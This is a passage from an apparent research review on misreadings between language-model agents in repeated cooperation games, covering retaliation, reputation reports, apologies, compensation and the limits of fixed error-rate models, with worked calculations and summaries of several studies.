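These models were more forgiving than most of the older ones, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different payoffs and prompts. When one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 had defected alone and did not apologise, the other still cooperated 46% of the time. The exploited copy of GPT-5.5 cooperated 66% of the time, that of Gemini 3.1 Pro 46% and that of Mistral Large 3 21%, but in these cases the defector had almost always apologised, which A would see no reason to do in the budget case.

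Some of the messages came close to a natural misunderstanding. The models could choose option A to defect or option B to cooperate. In one exchange, a Claude copy proposed that both choose B. The other promised to cooperate but proposed A, apparently confusing the two options. Each then chose the option the other had proposed, so the first copy defected and the second cooperated. This could easily have looked like a broken promise to the second copy, because its partner had suggested cooperating and then defected. But each scenario ended after one move, so the second copy had no chance to retaliate.

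In another exchange, both Claude copies described option A as cooperation, agreed to choose it, and did. Option A was actually defection, so both defected even though they had understood each other. Ufeoshi and colleagues picked these exchanges as illustrations and don't report how common they are.

### Two responses to betrayal

A model may also hold on to its reaction to one apparent betrayal. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) studied this with a stag hunt, a game in which each of four agents could cooperate by hunting stag or play safe by hunting hare. If all four chose stag, each earned 10 points. An agent that chose hare earned 3 points whatever the others did, and one that chose stag earned nothing if any other agent chose hare.

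Before each of five rounds, every agent broadcast one word. One agent followed a script, announcing "stag" and choosing hare every time. The others cooperated in 98% of their choices in the first round and 43% in the second.

El Mir and colleagues called a model defection-prone if, in more than half of its games, it chose hare in every round after the first betrayal. Mixtral did so in all 13 of its games in the first set, and DeepSeek-V3 in all 19. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which joined in a later set, did so in all 17. They called the other models cooperation-persistent. Qwen 2.5 switched permanently to hare in only 2 of 15 games and Llama 3.3 in 3 of 13.

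The persistent models may have kept cooperating because they gave the betrayal little weight, not because they forgave it. In their written reasoning, Qwen and Llama mentioned the betrayal in 16% to 21% of cases and wrote mostly about the need to coordinate, while Mixtral and Claude mentioned it in about 90%. A model's type can also vary with group size. GPT-4o was defection-prone in groups of four but cooperation-persistent in groups of five and six.

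Choosing hare is milder than retaliation, because it protects the agent that chooses it. It was also the right response in these games, since the scripted agent never changed. Defection-prone models earned 2.42 points a round and persistent ones 0.45. After a misreading, the advantage would be reversed, because the partner would still be choosing stag. An agent that switched to hare for good would earn 3 points a round instead of 10, and everyone else would lose as well.

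Cooperation could also collapse without any betrayal. In one version, agents could see messages only from their two neighbours in a ring. All four chose stag in 5% of rounds when their instructions mentioned this restriction, and in every round when the instructions didn't. The second set of instructions also left out the number of players, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, being told that they couldn't see every message seems to have made the agents more cautious.

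### When retaliation looks like hostility

After the first few exchanges, both agents have a record of defections to interpret, and the first misunderstanding can lead to a second. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines how a model draws conclusions about its partner from such a record. In the study, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek played thirty-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against simple programs, with 50 games against each of five strategies. The model saw up to ten past rounds and reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers cut off this reasoning after each sentence and measured which strategy the model had inferred and which move it was likely to make.

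Against tit-for-tat, the model got worse at identifying its partner's strategy as play went on. The average probability it gave the correct strategy fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its tendency to defect rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly misidentified its partner as a player that always defects.

Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the program defected only in response to the model's own defections. The model mistook the effects of its own behaviour for its partner's character. The mistake is partly excusable, because the two strategies look the same after ten rounds of mutual defection. The model could have told them apart by cooperating once and watching the program's next move.

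The model's chance of choosing the best move against tit-for-tat fell from 71% before any reasoning to 35% afterwards. In 94.6% of the rounds in which it ended with the wrong strategy, it had considered the right one and dropped it. In round 17 of one game, for example, it suggested that its partner might be playing tit-for-tat, but soon turned to the idea that the partner was trying to punish or exploit it, and defected.

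This was a small model playing against fixed programs without messages, and a stronger model may do better. But if agents A and B reasoned as this model did, each would treat the other's retaliation as further proof of bad faith. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) makes the related point that agents retaliate too much when there are errors if they cannot suppose that a partner meant to cooperate and failed.

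A conciliatory move can interrupt retaliation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each agent chose a number every round, and lower numbers were more cooperative. When the experimenters set one agent's number to 5.625, the other responded with 5. When they lowered it to 2.5 in the next round, the other went back to 3.75. Because the experimenters scripted the first agent's moves, this single demonstration doesn't show that an agent would make the first conciliatory move itself.

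### What a written reply adds

In these experiments, agents retaliate by choosing a move. B can also write to A: "You backed out of the second batch, so I'm leaving the third to you." A would then know what B believes, which it would not learn from a silent defection, but the message could make the conflict worse.

One reason is the message's angry tone. In the nuclear simulations, Payne found that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Those agents were playing enemies, and it is only a guess that an angry message would have the same effect between partners. A would have done nothing wrong, so the message could make B seem unreasonable or dishonest.

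B also states its interpretation as fact. In *AgentsNet* (2025), agents that solved problems by exchanging messages with their neighbours generally accepted what those neighbours told them and sometimes failed to question errors. A could check its log, but it might simply accept the accusation. Ufeoshi and colleagues found that some models apologise when they have done nothing wrong. When the two copies had no earlier history, Mistral Large 3 apologised every time its partner alone had defected. If A did the same, its apology would look to B like a confession.

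The accusation then stays in the transcript, and both agents reread it before later moves. A summary could make this worse by shortening "B says that A backed out" to "A backed out". A later copy of either agent that works from the summary would have no sign that anyone disputed the claim. The sentence might then increase suspicion, as the grudge does in Wu and Shi's stories.

The evidence for each step between the two agents is uneven.

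| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| B takes a delay for a refusal | Shown for short factual questions, inferred for promises |
| B decides that A has cheated | Inferred, partly from simulated enemies that took accidents for aggression |
| B defects | Shown when a prompt states that the partner defected |
| A defects in return, and so on | Single moves shown, the sequence calculated from them |
| B's accusation makes A's response harsher | Inferred |
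| The record of defections prolongs the conflict | Shown for one small model without messages |

### When other agents hear about it

B may also tell others. Suppose agent C is about to start a project with A and asks B what A is like to work with. B answers that A backs out of agreements. C hasn't seen A's message, "I'll hold off", so it can't notice that B misread it. Reid and colleagues warn that small errors can grow as agents pass messages along a chain. A fourth agent could hear that A is unreliable, rather than that it backed out once.

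Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, show how strongly agents can respond to such reports. They built a system called ALIGN, in which agents play a donation game. In each round, one agent decides whether to accept a loss to give another a larger benefit. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't return the favour, but it can post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

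Without these messages, the four reasoning models the researchers tested never gave anything. With them, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode always gave, o4-mini gave 98% of the time, and the other two gave about 70% of the time. The agents cooperated largely because of what others might say about them, and they acted on what others told them. When the researchers added an agent that always defected, the rest gave to it less and less as criticism of it spread.

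The same mechanism would punish A for something it had not done. Zhu and colleagues tested false reports by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and criticised everybody else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the reports with their own experience and discounted the false ones. B's false report would be harder to detect, because B writes it in good faith, has a good record and has no ally whose praise might expose it. An agent that had worked with A could still dispute the report, but a newcomer such as C would have no experience to compare it with.

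The wording of B's report to C probably matters. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had a shared convention for what the digits meant, and several models did worse even with one. C could see that A might mean a delay if B quoted A's sentence, "I'll hold off", but not if B wrote "A backed out".

A false report can also lead to true reports of other defections. One rule that Zhu and colleagues use to show how cooperation can last is to give only to recipients who have never defected. Suppose that agents apply this rule to B's report, and that refusing a reported defector itself counts as a defection. C refuses A and gets a bad record, the next agent then refuses C, and in time the whole group could stop cooperating. Real agents may apply the rule less strictly, and an agent that knew why C had refused A might excuse it.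 But A doesn't know why, so it would report C for defecting without cause, and anyone who checked would find that C really had refused.

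## Why a fixed error rate describes misreading poorly

B's report about A resulted from one sentence that B misread and would probably misread again. Game theorists usually model such an error as the toss of a weighted coin. In every round, each move has the same small probability ε of being carried out or perceived as its opposite, and ε covers every kind of error between the players.

The case against using this model for misreadings starts from four of its assumptions:

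1. Errors in different rounds are independent.
2. Every reader and every message has the same chance of error.
3. An error can only turn cooperation into defection, or defection into cooperation.
4. The players can't affect the chance of an error.

Language violates all four assumptions to some degree. Every model is a simplification, so a critic also has to show that the false assumptions lead to wrong predictions or bad advice.

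### Errors that repeat

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* provides most of the evidence that misreadings are neither independent nor equally likely. In that paper, misreadings recurred at temperature 0, and their rate depended on both the reader and the message.

An error that B makes every time it receives a particular message can still look random if that message is rare. If A writes "I'll hold off" once a month among many other messages, B's misreadings will be scattered much as independent errors would be. But if A writes it whenever it delays a batch, B will misread it every time A is busy, perhaps several days in a row.

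A model that gives every agent the same average chance of misreading can miss important differences, because two populations can have the same average error rate and very different relationships between their agents. Those differences can matter even to someone who runs thousands of agents and may not care which of them misread.

### Two populations with the same error rate

The following comparison is an original calculation, not a published result. It uses the usual payoffs. Every agent plays generous tit-for-tat and forgives one in three perceived defections, the most these payoffs allow. Agents always recognise a defection but sometimes mistake cooperation for defection.

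In the first population, every agent misreads 4% of cooperative messages, independently each time. Let c be the long-run probability that an agent cooperates. Its partner then reads cooperation with probability 0.96c, and forgives a third of the time otherwise, so

c = 0.96c + ⅓(1 − 0.96c),

which gives c = 1/1.08, or about 93%. Letting agents also mistake 4% of defections for cooperation leaves the figure at 93%.

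In the second population, 96% of agents never misread anything and 4% misread every cooperative message. If B is one of the 4%, it reads a defection in every round and cooperates only when it forgives, a third of the time. A reads B correctly, so it cooperates after B cooperates and forgives a third of B's defections, which gives a probability of ⅓ + ⅔ × ⅓ = 5/9. The average of the two agents' cooperation rates is 44%.

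| Pair | Share of pairs | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent misreads | 92.16% | 100% |
| One agent misreads | 7.68% | 44% |
| Both agents misread | 0.16% | 33% |
| All pairs | 100% | 96% |

The second population has a better average than the first, but about one pair in 13 is stuck in a pattern where cooperation barely works. The harm is also uneven. In a pair with one misreader, the misreader earns 2.70 points a round, while its partner, which has read everything correctly, earns 1.59. In the first population, only about 2% of pairs get through 50 rounds without an error, but none of them is stuck.

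More forgiveness raises cooperation, but B would still believe that A had defected in every round. If every agent forgave three in four perceived defections, a pair with one misreader would cooperate 84% of the time. However, a player that always defected would then average 4 points a round against these agents, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

The example is extreme, since hardly any reader would misread everything. Suppose instead that B misreads one kind of message, which A uses at random in one round out of five. The pair then cooperates about 83% of the time. A model with independent errors reproduces that rate if it gives B an error rate of 20% and A a rate of zero. Even the reader that misreads everything fits such a model, with a rate of 100%. So most of the inaccuracy in the calculation comes from assuming that every pair has the same rate. Persistence matters more for the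 remedy, because correcting a persistent misreading once could prevent many later errors, whereas correcting an independent error doesn't make later ones less likely.

### More than two moves

According to Pitre and colleagues, language models that misinterpret a question may mistake its topic, the relation it asks for, a constraint or the wording. B could likewise misjudge which batch A means, how long A will wait, or whether A is promising anything, and none of these misreadings is simply the opposite of what A meant.

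It is reasonable to predict B's next move from whether B perceives a breach, since B must eventually cooperate or defect. But to choose a useful reply, A also needs to know how B misread the message. "I'll do it this afternoon" helps if B thinks A has refused, but not if B thinks A is talking about batch 3. The two-move model also misses errors that waste work without looking like a breach, such as both agents cleaning batch 6.

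Errors about the rules are harder to describe with a fixed error rate. Suppose A writes, "Let's pause the shared batches until the new file arrives." A means the two batches that depend on the file, but B thinks the whole agreement is suspended. B spends its budget on its own team's work each day, and A sees repeated defections. B is following the rules it thinks are in force. It isn't retaliating, and it hasn't misperceived any of A's moves. If A forgives B, B carries on as before, and if A retaliates, B may think A has started an unprovoked conflict.

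### When words are part of the payoff

Some economists think that a game's definition should include how its actions are described. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people's choices changed with the wording while the money stayed the same. Participants cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street game". People were also less willing to give money away when the instructions called this "boosting" someone instead of "donating". Capraro and colleagues conclude that a player's utility, the quantity the player tries to maximise, has to depend on language as well as outcomes.

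They tested the idea on the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. They collected 61 sets of instructions from 12 articles, and GPT-4 estimated how positively people would view keeping everything, splitting equally and giving everything away, as described in each set. They report that these scores helped explain people's behavior beyond what the money explained. The articles averaged about five sets each, so each article's trend is based on few data points, and GPT-4's estimates may reflect prior information about how such experiments usually turn out.

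*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews several ways to write such a utility. In one, by Krupka and Weber, the utility of an action a is

u(a) = v(π(a)) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the player's monetary payoff, v is the value the player puts on it, N(a) is how socially appropriate the action seems, and γ is how much the player cares about that.

A misread rule could change B's choice. Suppose that B considers breaking an agreement as bad as losing 3 points. If A cooperates, B then gets 3 for cooperating and 5 − 3 = 2 for defecting. If A defects, B gets 0 for cooperating and 1 − 3 = −2 for defecting. B does better by cooperating either way. But if B misreads a sentence and thinks the agreement is suspended, it no longer subtracts the 3 points, so it is back in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where it does better by defecting.

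The review also describes an experiment by Kessler and Leider that supports this view of agreements. Participants contributed more when they could first agree on how much to contribute, and Kessler and Leider attributed this to the agreement raising the norm.

Labels can affect language models as strongly as they affected those human participants. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models nearly always cooperated when the options were called Cooperate and Defect, even when the payoffs changed. Renaming the options Circle and Square produced erratic, mixed play in all four models tested.

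*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) provides contrary evidence. Its agents decided how many tokens to contribute to a common fund, and one version of the instructions described the game as a community project. Llama 3.3 contributed 94% of its tokens with or without that description. The paper concludes that strategic calculation matters more than phrasing. That seems too strong for o1-mini, whose share of free riders fell from 69% to 46% when the game was described as a community project.

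Formal theory can still represent misreadings about rules. *Language-based Games* (2013) defines utility over sets of statements in a chosen language, and ordinary game theory is the special case in which the statements describe only outcomes. A modeller could include "the agreement is suspended" among the statements B believes, but would have to specify that belief and its consequences. A probability of flipping a move can't specify either.

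### Messages made of numbers

In the standard model, the only possible information error is that a player misperceives a move. But a message can also change play before anyone moves. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Numbers Start Talking*, using 26,880 games played by GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3. In each game, two copies of a model, each instructed to be cooperative or selfish, played the prisoner's dilemma or one of three related games, either once or for ten rounds.

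In some games, the agents wrote to each other in English before choosing. In others, each sent a message of ten numbers with no agreed meaning. In the control games, agents either produced ten numbers that were supposed to be random, saw numbers from a random-number generator, or saw no messages.

The effect of writing in English differed sharply between models. In single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish Claude agents cooperated 2% of the time after writing in English and 53% after exchanging decimal numbers. English also reduced cooperation between selfish DeepSeek agents, from an average of 74% in the other conditions to 33%. It raised cooperation between selfish GPT-4o agents from zero without messages to 14%.

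Random numbers could also reduce cooperation. Two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59% of the time when they saw numbers from the random number generator, against 95% in the other conditions. The particular numbers apparently didn't matter. Across the single-round games, Buscemi and colleagues found no link between the generator's numbers and the recipient's move in any of the 53 combinations of model, game, personalities and number format they could test. They found a link in 21 of 60 combinations when the partner had written the numbers as a message, and in 23 of 57 when the partner had only been trying to produce random numbers.

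Buscemi and colleagues did not measure how often agents misread messages. They could not have done so for messages made of numbers, because nobody had defined what the numbers meant. GPT-4o agents often sent messages that repeated a payoff from the game. In the stag hunt, the cooperative agent often sent a row of fours and got back a row of threes. After this exchange, it cooperated in nine games and defected in nine others. It is hard to say what a correct reading of the fours would have been.

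The experiments do show that treating language as noise on top of moves misses some of its effect. In a single round, neither agent has seen the other move, so errors in perceiving moves cannot explain why messages changed the agents' choices. Messages also do not always disrupt play. The agents that Lorè and colleagues studied played more steadily with messages than without.

### The language and format of the record

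A model's play can also change when researchers present the same game differently. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 ten-round games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. They multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which in theory should matter no more than quoting a price in cents instead of dollars. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate still ranged from 27% to 91%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%.

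Within each model, the size of this effect differed by a factor of about two between prompt languages. Language may not be the whole cause, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts, unlike the others, described the payoffs as penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) had earlier compared English with Vietnamese using older models, and reports that the wording sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

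The averages in the study by Han and colleagues were misleading in the same way as the average in the two-population example. Several models responded to the payoff factors in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancelled out in the average. Average cooperation across the five models varied by only 15 percentage points, but cooperation in three of the models varied by more than that.

The format of the history seems to matter less consistently. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varied how much detail the prompt gave about past actions and rewards in a routing game, and whether it gave the full text of earlier rounds or a summary. These choices changed how the agents played. But *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found only small effects in the prisoner's dilemma. Switching the history between a table and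 a narrative, or adding summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6 points and had no statistically significant effect on the other three models.

Rewriting the agent's persona had a much larger effect. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98% of the time with a plain version of the persona and 23% with a more descriptive version meant to express the same strategy. Against fixed programs, the same change made an average difference of 27 points. The two copies evidently reinforced each other's response to the wording. With DeepSeek, however, the difference was smaller between copies than against programs.

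These experiments give a reason to doubt that an error rate measured with one language, prompt or partner will hold for another. They don't measure misreading either, though, since a model might understand both versions of a prompt and still choose differently. The mixed results on history format make it hard to say how much a summary's style, as opposed to its content, affects the agents that work from it.

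### Errors that the players can influence

A could have chosen clearer words than "I'll hold off". In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, rewriting messages before sending them reduced the misreading rate from 4.2% to 2.3%, so the writer partly controlled the chance of an error.

One reply is to set the fixed rate at the 2.3% that remains once the writer has taken reasonable care. This works well enough if both agents want A to be understood, but less well if A can gain from confusion. A might write vaguely, skip a batch, and blame B for misreading the message. Forgiving errors doesn't make them more common in the standard model, but it might with language, because a partner that forgives misunderstandings gives a dishonest writer a reason to create or invent them. This is an argument about incentives, and none of the experiments above tested whether language models behave this way.

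### What richer models can represent

Many game theorists would answer that these objections apply only to the simplest model of error. In games with *imperfect private monitoring*, each player receives a separate, unreliable signal of the partner's move. These signals can be correlated across rounds, which models a reader that keeps making the same mistake, or between players, which models how far they agree about the past. Other models make the signals public. In a prisoner's dilemma designed by Zhu and colleagues, other agents never saw a player's move, only the message its opponent published about it. Everyone therefore had the same text, though it could be wrong.

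A modeller can also treat the kind of reader as hidden information. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* does this. The sender starts with a probability for each model that might be reading and updates these probabilities as it sees more answers. For an intended task z*, a message m, a context x and a reader R, the risk of misreading is

P(Y^I = 1 | m, z*, x, R).

Misreading therefore has a probability like any other error, and the fixed rate ε is the average of that probability over all messages, tasks, contexts and readers. So the two-population example is an objection to the averaging, not to using probability.

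In *Language Barriers*, the economists Blume and Board (2009) use ordinary game theory to show how misunderstanding can arise without channel noise or a conflict of interest. It arises because a player doesn't know which messages its partner can use or understand.

In their simplest example, a sender knows a number t, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a receiver tries to guess it. Both lose the square of the error. For A and B, t could be the share of a batch that A has finished. The sender can always stay silent. With probability p it also has a message it can use, such as "mostly done", but the receiver doesn't know whether it has. In equilibrium, a sender that has the message uses it whenever t is at least

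θ = (4p + √(9 − 8p) − 3)/(4p).

With p = ½, θ is about 0.62. The receiver guesses 0.81 if it gets the message and 0.43 if it hears nothing. It would guess 0.50 if it knew that the sender had no message to use, and 0.31 if it knew that the sender could have used one and chose silence. Its guess after silence is therefore too low in the first case and too high in the second, although both players are doing the best they can. In Blume and Board's terms, silence has no definite meaning, because what it indicates depends on what else the sender could have said. The journal version, *Language Barriers* (2013), adds that communication can suffer badly even if both players know that their language skills are adequate.

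This is much closer to a real misunderstanding than a flipped move is. But in an equilibrium each player knows the other's strategy, so the receiver knows how each type of sender uses silence and allows for it. The receiver is unsure why the sender is silent, but it knows how likely each explanation is. B, in contrast, is confident that "I'll hold off" is a refusal and doesn't know that A uses the phrase for delays.

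Hagenbach and Koessler's *Partial Language Competence* relaxes this requirement. A player in their model has only a rough idea of how its partner uses messages the player doesn't understand. That idea must still be correct on average, and the player knows which messages it doesn't understand, whereas B thinks it understood A perfectly. A model of B would need to allow false beliefs about language that last for some time. Theorists can build one, but they would need data on what readers believe and how quickly they learn. Researchers have barely begun to collect such data for agents that deal with each other repeatedly.

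### What survives of the simple model

The simple model's best-known prediction, that strict reciprocity is fragile and a little generosity helps, also holds when misreadings are systematic. Suppose two agents play strict tit-for-tat and B misreads every cooperative message as defection. B defects from round 2 and A from round 3, and neither cooperates again. Independent errors that only make cooperation look like defection eventually lead every pair to the same outcome. A fixed rate is also a fair first approximation when agents have similar reading ability, vary their wording and want to be understood.

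The strongest objection is that error rates are unequal, because the differences appear in the data and change what happens to particular pairs. Misreadings about rules are probably just as serious when they occur, but nobody has measured how often they do. The independence assumption is a smaller problem, since giving each reader its own error rate fixes much of it. The point about control holds for honest writers but hasn't been tested for dishonest ones.

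The simple model is least reliable for advising one particular pair. If errors are independent and occur in 4% of rounds, B should perceive about two breaches in 50 rounds with a partner that always cooperates, and the chance of perceiving ten or more is below 1 in 10,000. If B has counted ten, either A is defecting or B keeps misreading it, and B can't find out which by forgiving A more often.

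## Clarifying, apologising and forgiving

B could ask what A meant, but it has no reason to unless it suspects that it misread the message. Every remedy except generosity requires at least one of the agents to know something about the error, and after a misreading often neither does.

| Remedy | What an agent has to know | After B misreads "I'll hold off" |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | A has to foresee how B might misread the message | Prevents the error |
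| Clarification | A or B has to suspect a misreading | Corrects B's belief |
| Generosity | Nothing about the cause | Restores cooperation but leaves B's belief as it was |
| Contrition or apology | The offender has to know what it did wrong | A did nothing wrong, and B thinks its own defection was justified |

A may be in a better position than B to suspect a misreading. B already has an explanation for what happened, but A sees a reliable partner defect for no apparent reason. A should therefore consider whether B has information that A lacks or is acting on a mistaken belief.

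### Stating what will happen

Clearer wording can prevent errors that an agent would otherwise have to notice later. In one experiment in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, a language model rewrote 1,579 questions before the five readers saw them. Using a list of features that had made earlier messages risky, the model wrote four new versions of each question. A separate check removed any version that changed the task, and the software then sent whichever remaining version, including the original, had the lowest predicted risk.

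When the model rewrote the questions using the list of risky features, the misreading rate fell from 4.16% to 2.31%. Without the list, it fell only to 3.85%. Nearly all of the difference came from adding a line specifying the kind of answer wanted, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer." The model kept the question and added such a line in 97% of the guided rewrites, but left it out of 95% of the unguided ones.

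The repair helped all five readers, by amounts ranging from about half a point for the best three to 5 points for Nemotron. But the test probably overstated the benefit, because the added line resolved the exact choice the readers faced, such as whether to name a thing or say what kind of thing it was. A promise can go wrong in more ways than that. The share of wrong answers fell by one point, from 59.3% to 58.3%.

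A's sentence has a similar gap, which "I'll process batch 2 this afternoon, after your urgent run" would fill.

### When a question is worth asking

A second experiment tested whether the sender should learn about the reader first. The sender could ask one test question and use the answer to update its guess about which model the reader was. Over 99,435 trials, the misreading rate was 3.84% when the sender never asked a question and 3.80% when it always did. On a second set of messages, always asking raised the rate slightly, from 3.93% to 3.96%. Under the best rule, the sender asked in about 18% of trials and the rate was 3.79%.

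The gain could hardly have been larger, since even a sender that knew the reader's identity had a rate of 3.77%. A question helps only if some answer to it would make the sender choose a different message. If L(m, R) is the expected loss from sending message m to reader R, the value of hearing an answer y is

min_m E[L(m, R)] − E_y[min_m E[L(m, R) | y]].

The first term is the loss from the best message the sender can choose without asking. The second is the average loss from the best message it can choose after hearing the answer. If one wording is best for every reader, the two terms are equal and asking does not reduce the loss. This was nearly true here, because stating the expected answer helped every reader.

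These questions were about the reader in general. A could instead test B's reading of the message directly by asking, "What do you expect me to do with batch 2?" The experiment didn't include questions like that, so its tiny gains are little evidence of how well they would work.

To estimate roughly what a direct question could be worth to B, suppose both agents play tit-for-tat, B thinks A has defected, and there is a 44% chance that B is wrong, as in the earlier example with 86 perceived breaches. If B is wrong and retaliates, it earns 5 points and 0 points in alternate rounds, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ²) instead of 3/(1 − δ). B therefore loses about 1.1 points at δ = 0.8, and about 24 at δ = 0.98, when the relationship lasts 50 rounds on average. If B could always learn the truth by asking before its next move, the question would be worth about half a point in the short relationship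 and more than 10 points in the long one.

Confirming every message would be wasteful. At a misreading rate of 3%, two agents that confirmed each of 50 messages would send at least 50 more to catch one or two errors. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* warns that routine clarification in large networks can cause "query flooding", in which the questions overload the system. It seems more sensible to confirm only messages that appear to change an agreement.

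B can misread the clarification too. If errors were independent, B would misread both a message and its correction only about once in 1,100 messages. But misreadings tend to recur, so A has to use different words instead of just replying, "I only said I'd hold off."

### What four models did after apologising

Ufeoshi and colleagues ran 8,640 games in which two copies of a model could apologise before their next move. In most of the games, the researchers specified what had happened in the previous two rounds and who had apologised in the earlier of the two.

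GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 also apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Claude Opus 4.8 was less consistent, and its apologies depended on earlier ones. When it had defected and the other copy had cooperated, it apologised about 70% of the time if both copies had apologised in the previous round, but 23% of the time if it alone had apologised.

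The table shows how often each copy cooperated next when one had defected alone and apologised.

| Model | The copy that apologised | Its partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Claude cooperated only 41% of the time when it had defected alone and not apologised, so its apologies were at least a sign that it was more likely to cooperate. Mistral could be less likely to cooperate after apologising. When both copies had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it hadn't. The models chose when to apologise, so these figures can't show whether the apologies changed anything.

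In these games, both copies received the same correct account of the previous round, and none of the outcomes resulted from a misreading. A and B, by contrast, would first have to work out what had happened.

### Apologising for something one did not do

In the round where B retaliates, A cooperates and B defects. In the 30 games where Mistral was in A's position and knew only about the latest round, both copies apologised and then both defected. In this position, Claude cooperated 48% of the time after apologising and 68% of the time when it didn't apologise.

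Such an apology would confirm B's mistake more strongly if A's model apologises mainly after its own defections. When Gemini knew about two rounds, it apologised 97 percentage points more often after defecting alone than after its partner had defected alone. It therefore apologised at most 3% of the time when it was the victim, so an apology was at least 34 times as likely when it was the defector. If B starts out 56% sure that A cheated, an apology from a model with this habit should make B about 98% sure.

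B would learn almost nothing from an apology by Mistral, because Mistral apologised in both positions. So a mistaken apology misleads B most when it comes from a model that usually apologises only for its own defections.

A could instead apologise for its wording without admitting that it broke a promise: "Sorry, my message was unclear. I'm processing batch 2 this afternoon." Whether language models reliably notice the difference between these two kinds of apology is an open question.

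Only B has actually defected, and it might apologise first. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting alone, even when they also knew about the previous round. Either model in B's place might therefore apologise for retaliating while still believing that A had started it. The apology would at least give A a reason to ask what B was retaliating for.

### Paying compensation

In 480 of the games, a copy that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. When one player defected alone, it had no penalty points and its partner had 10, so taking over 5 made their penalties equal. No model took over any points after it had cooperated. The results after one copy had defected alone were as follows.

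| Model | Games with payment | Average payment | Both cooperated after payment | Both cooperated after an apology without payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one such game |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No such games |

Gemini's results suggest that payment can persuade a partner when words alone don't. Gemini cooperated in all 22 games in which it apologised without paying, but its partner defected in 18 of them. Claude's results suggest the opposite, and Mistral's partner almost never responded to being paid. To find out what compensation does, the researchers would have to decide at random who pays.

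Talking sometimes seems to have disrupted cooperation. In these games, Claude apologised ten times after both copies had cooperated, and each time both then defected. In some of its messages, it had again mistaken option A for cooperation.

### Excuses that may be lies

An agent that accepts explanations can also be deceived by false ones. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), Arechar, Dreber and colleagues tested this on 312 people who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. The computer reversed one choice in eight. In half of the sessions, players sent a message with each move, "I chose A" (cooperate) or "I chose B" (defect). The partner saw the message and the action, but not the original choice.

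A player who appeared to defect but had sent "I chose A" was in effect making an excuse.

| | Cooperation worth twice its cost | Cooperation worth 1.5 times its cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation without messages | 47% | 39% |
| First-round cooperation with messages | 60% | 28% |
| Messages that were true | 78% | 68% |
| Players who lied at least once | 92% | 98% |
| Excuses that were true | 24% | 8% |
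| Partner cooperated after an excuse | 33% | 14% |

Messages increased cooperation when its benefit was higher. They seem to have reduced it when the benefit was lower, although that drop fell just short of statistical significance. In the study by Rand and colleagues, where the computer displayed players' real intentions, cooperation rose sharply even at the lower benefit. Players apparently needed more evidence of a partner's intentions than the partner's word.

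Players mostly gave a partner one chance. In the games with the higher benefit, they cooperated after 52% of excuses from a partner who had cooperated in the round before, but after only 16% of excuses that were the partner's second in a row. If the partner admitted to defecting after a round of cooperation, they cooperated 29% of the time.

Players could exploit this leniency. The researchers estimate that a fifth of players in the games with the lower benefit always defected and always claimed to have cooperated. These players earned 0.39 points a round, more than those using any other strategy. In the other games, only 6% of players did this, and they earned about as much as the cooperators.

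In this experiment, a message accompanied every move, so an honest player could explain an error without having noticed it. A and B could do the same by posting a short status line for each batch, such as "Batch 2: mine, queued for 3 p.m." B would then see A's plan even if neither suspected a misunderstanding. If B could also see the job queue, it could check the status line itself.

### Generosity and trust

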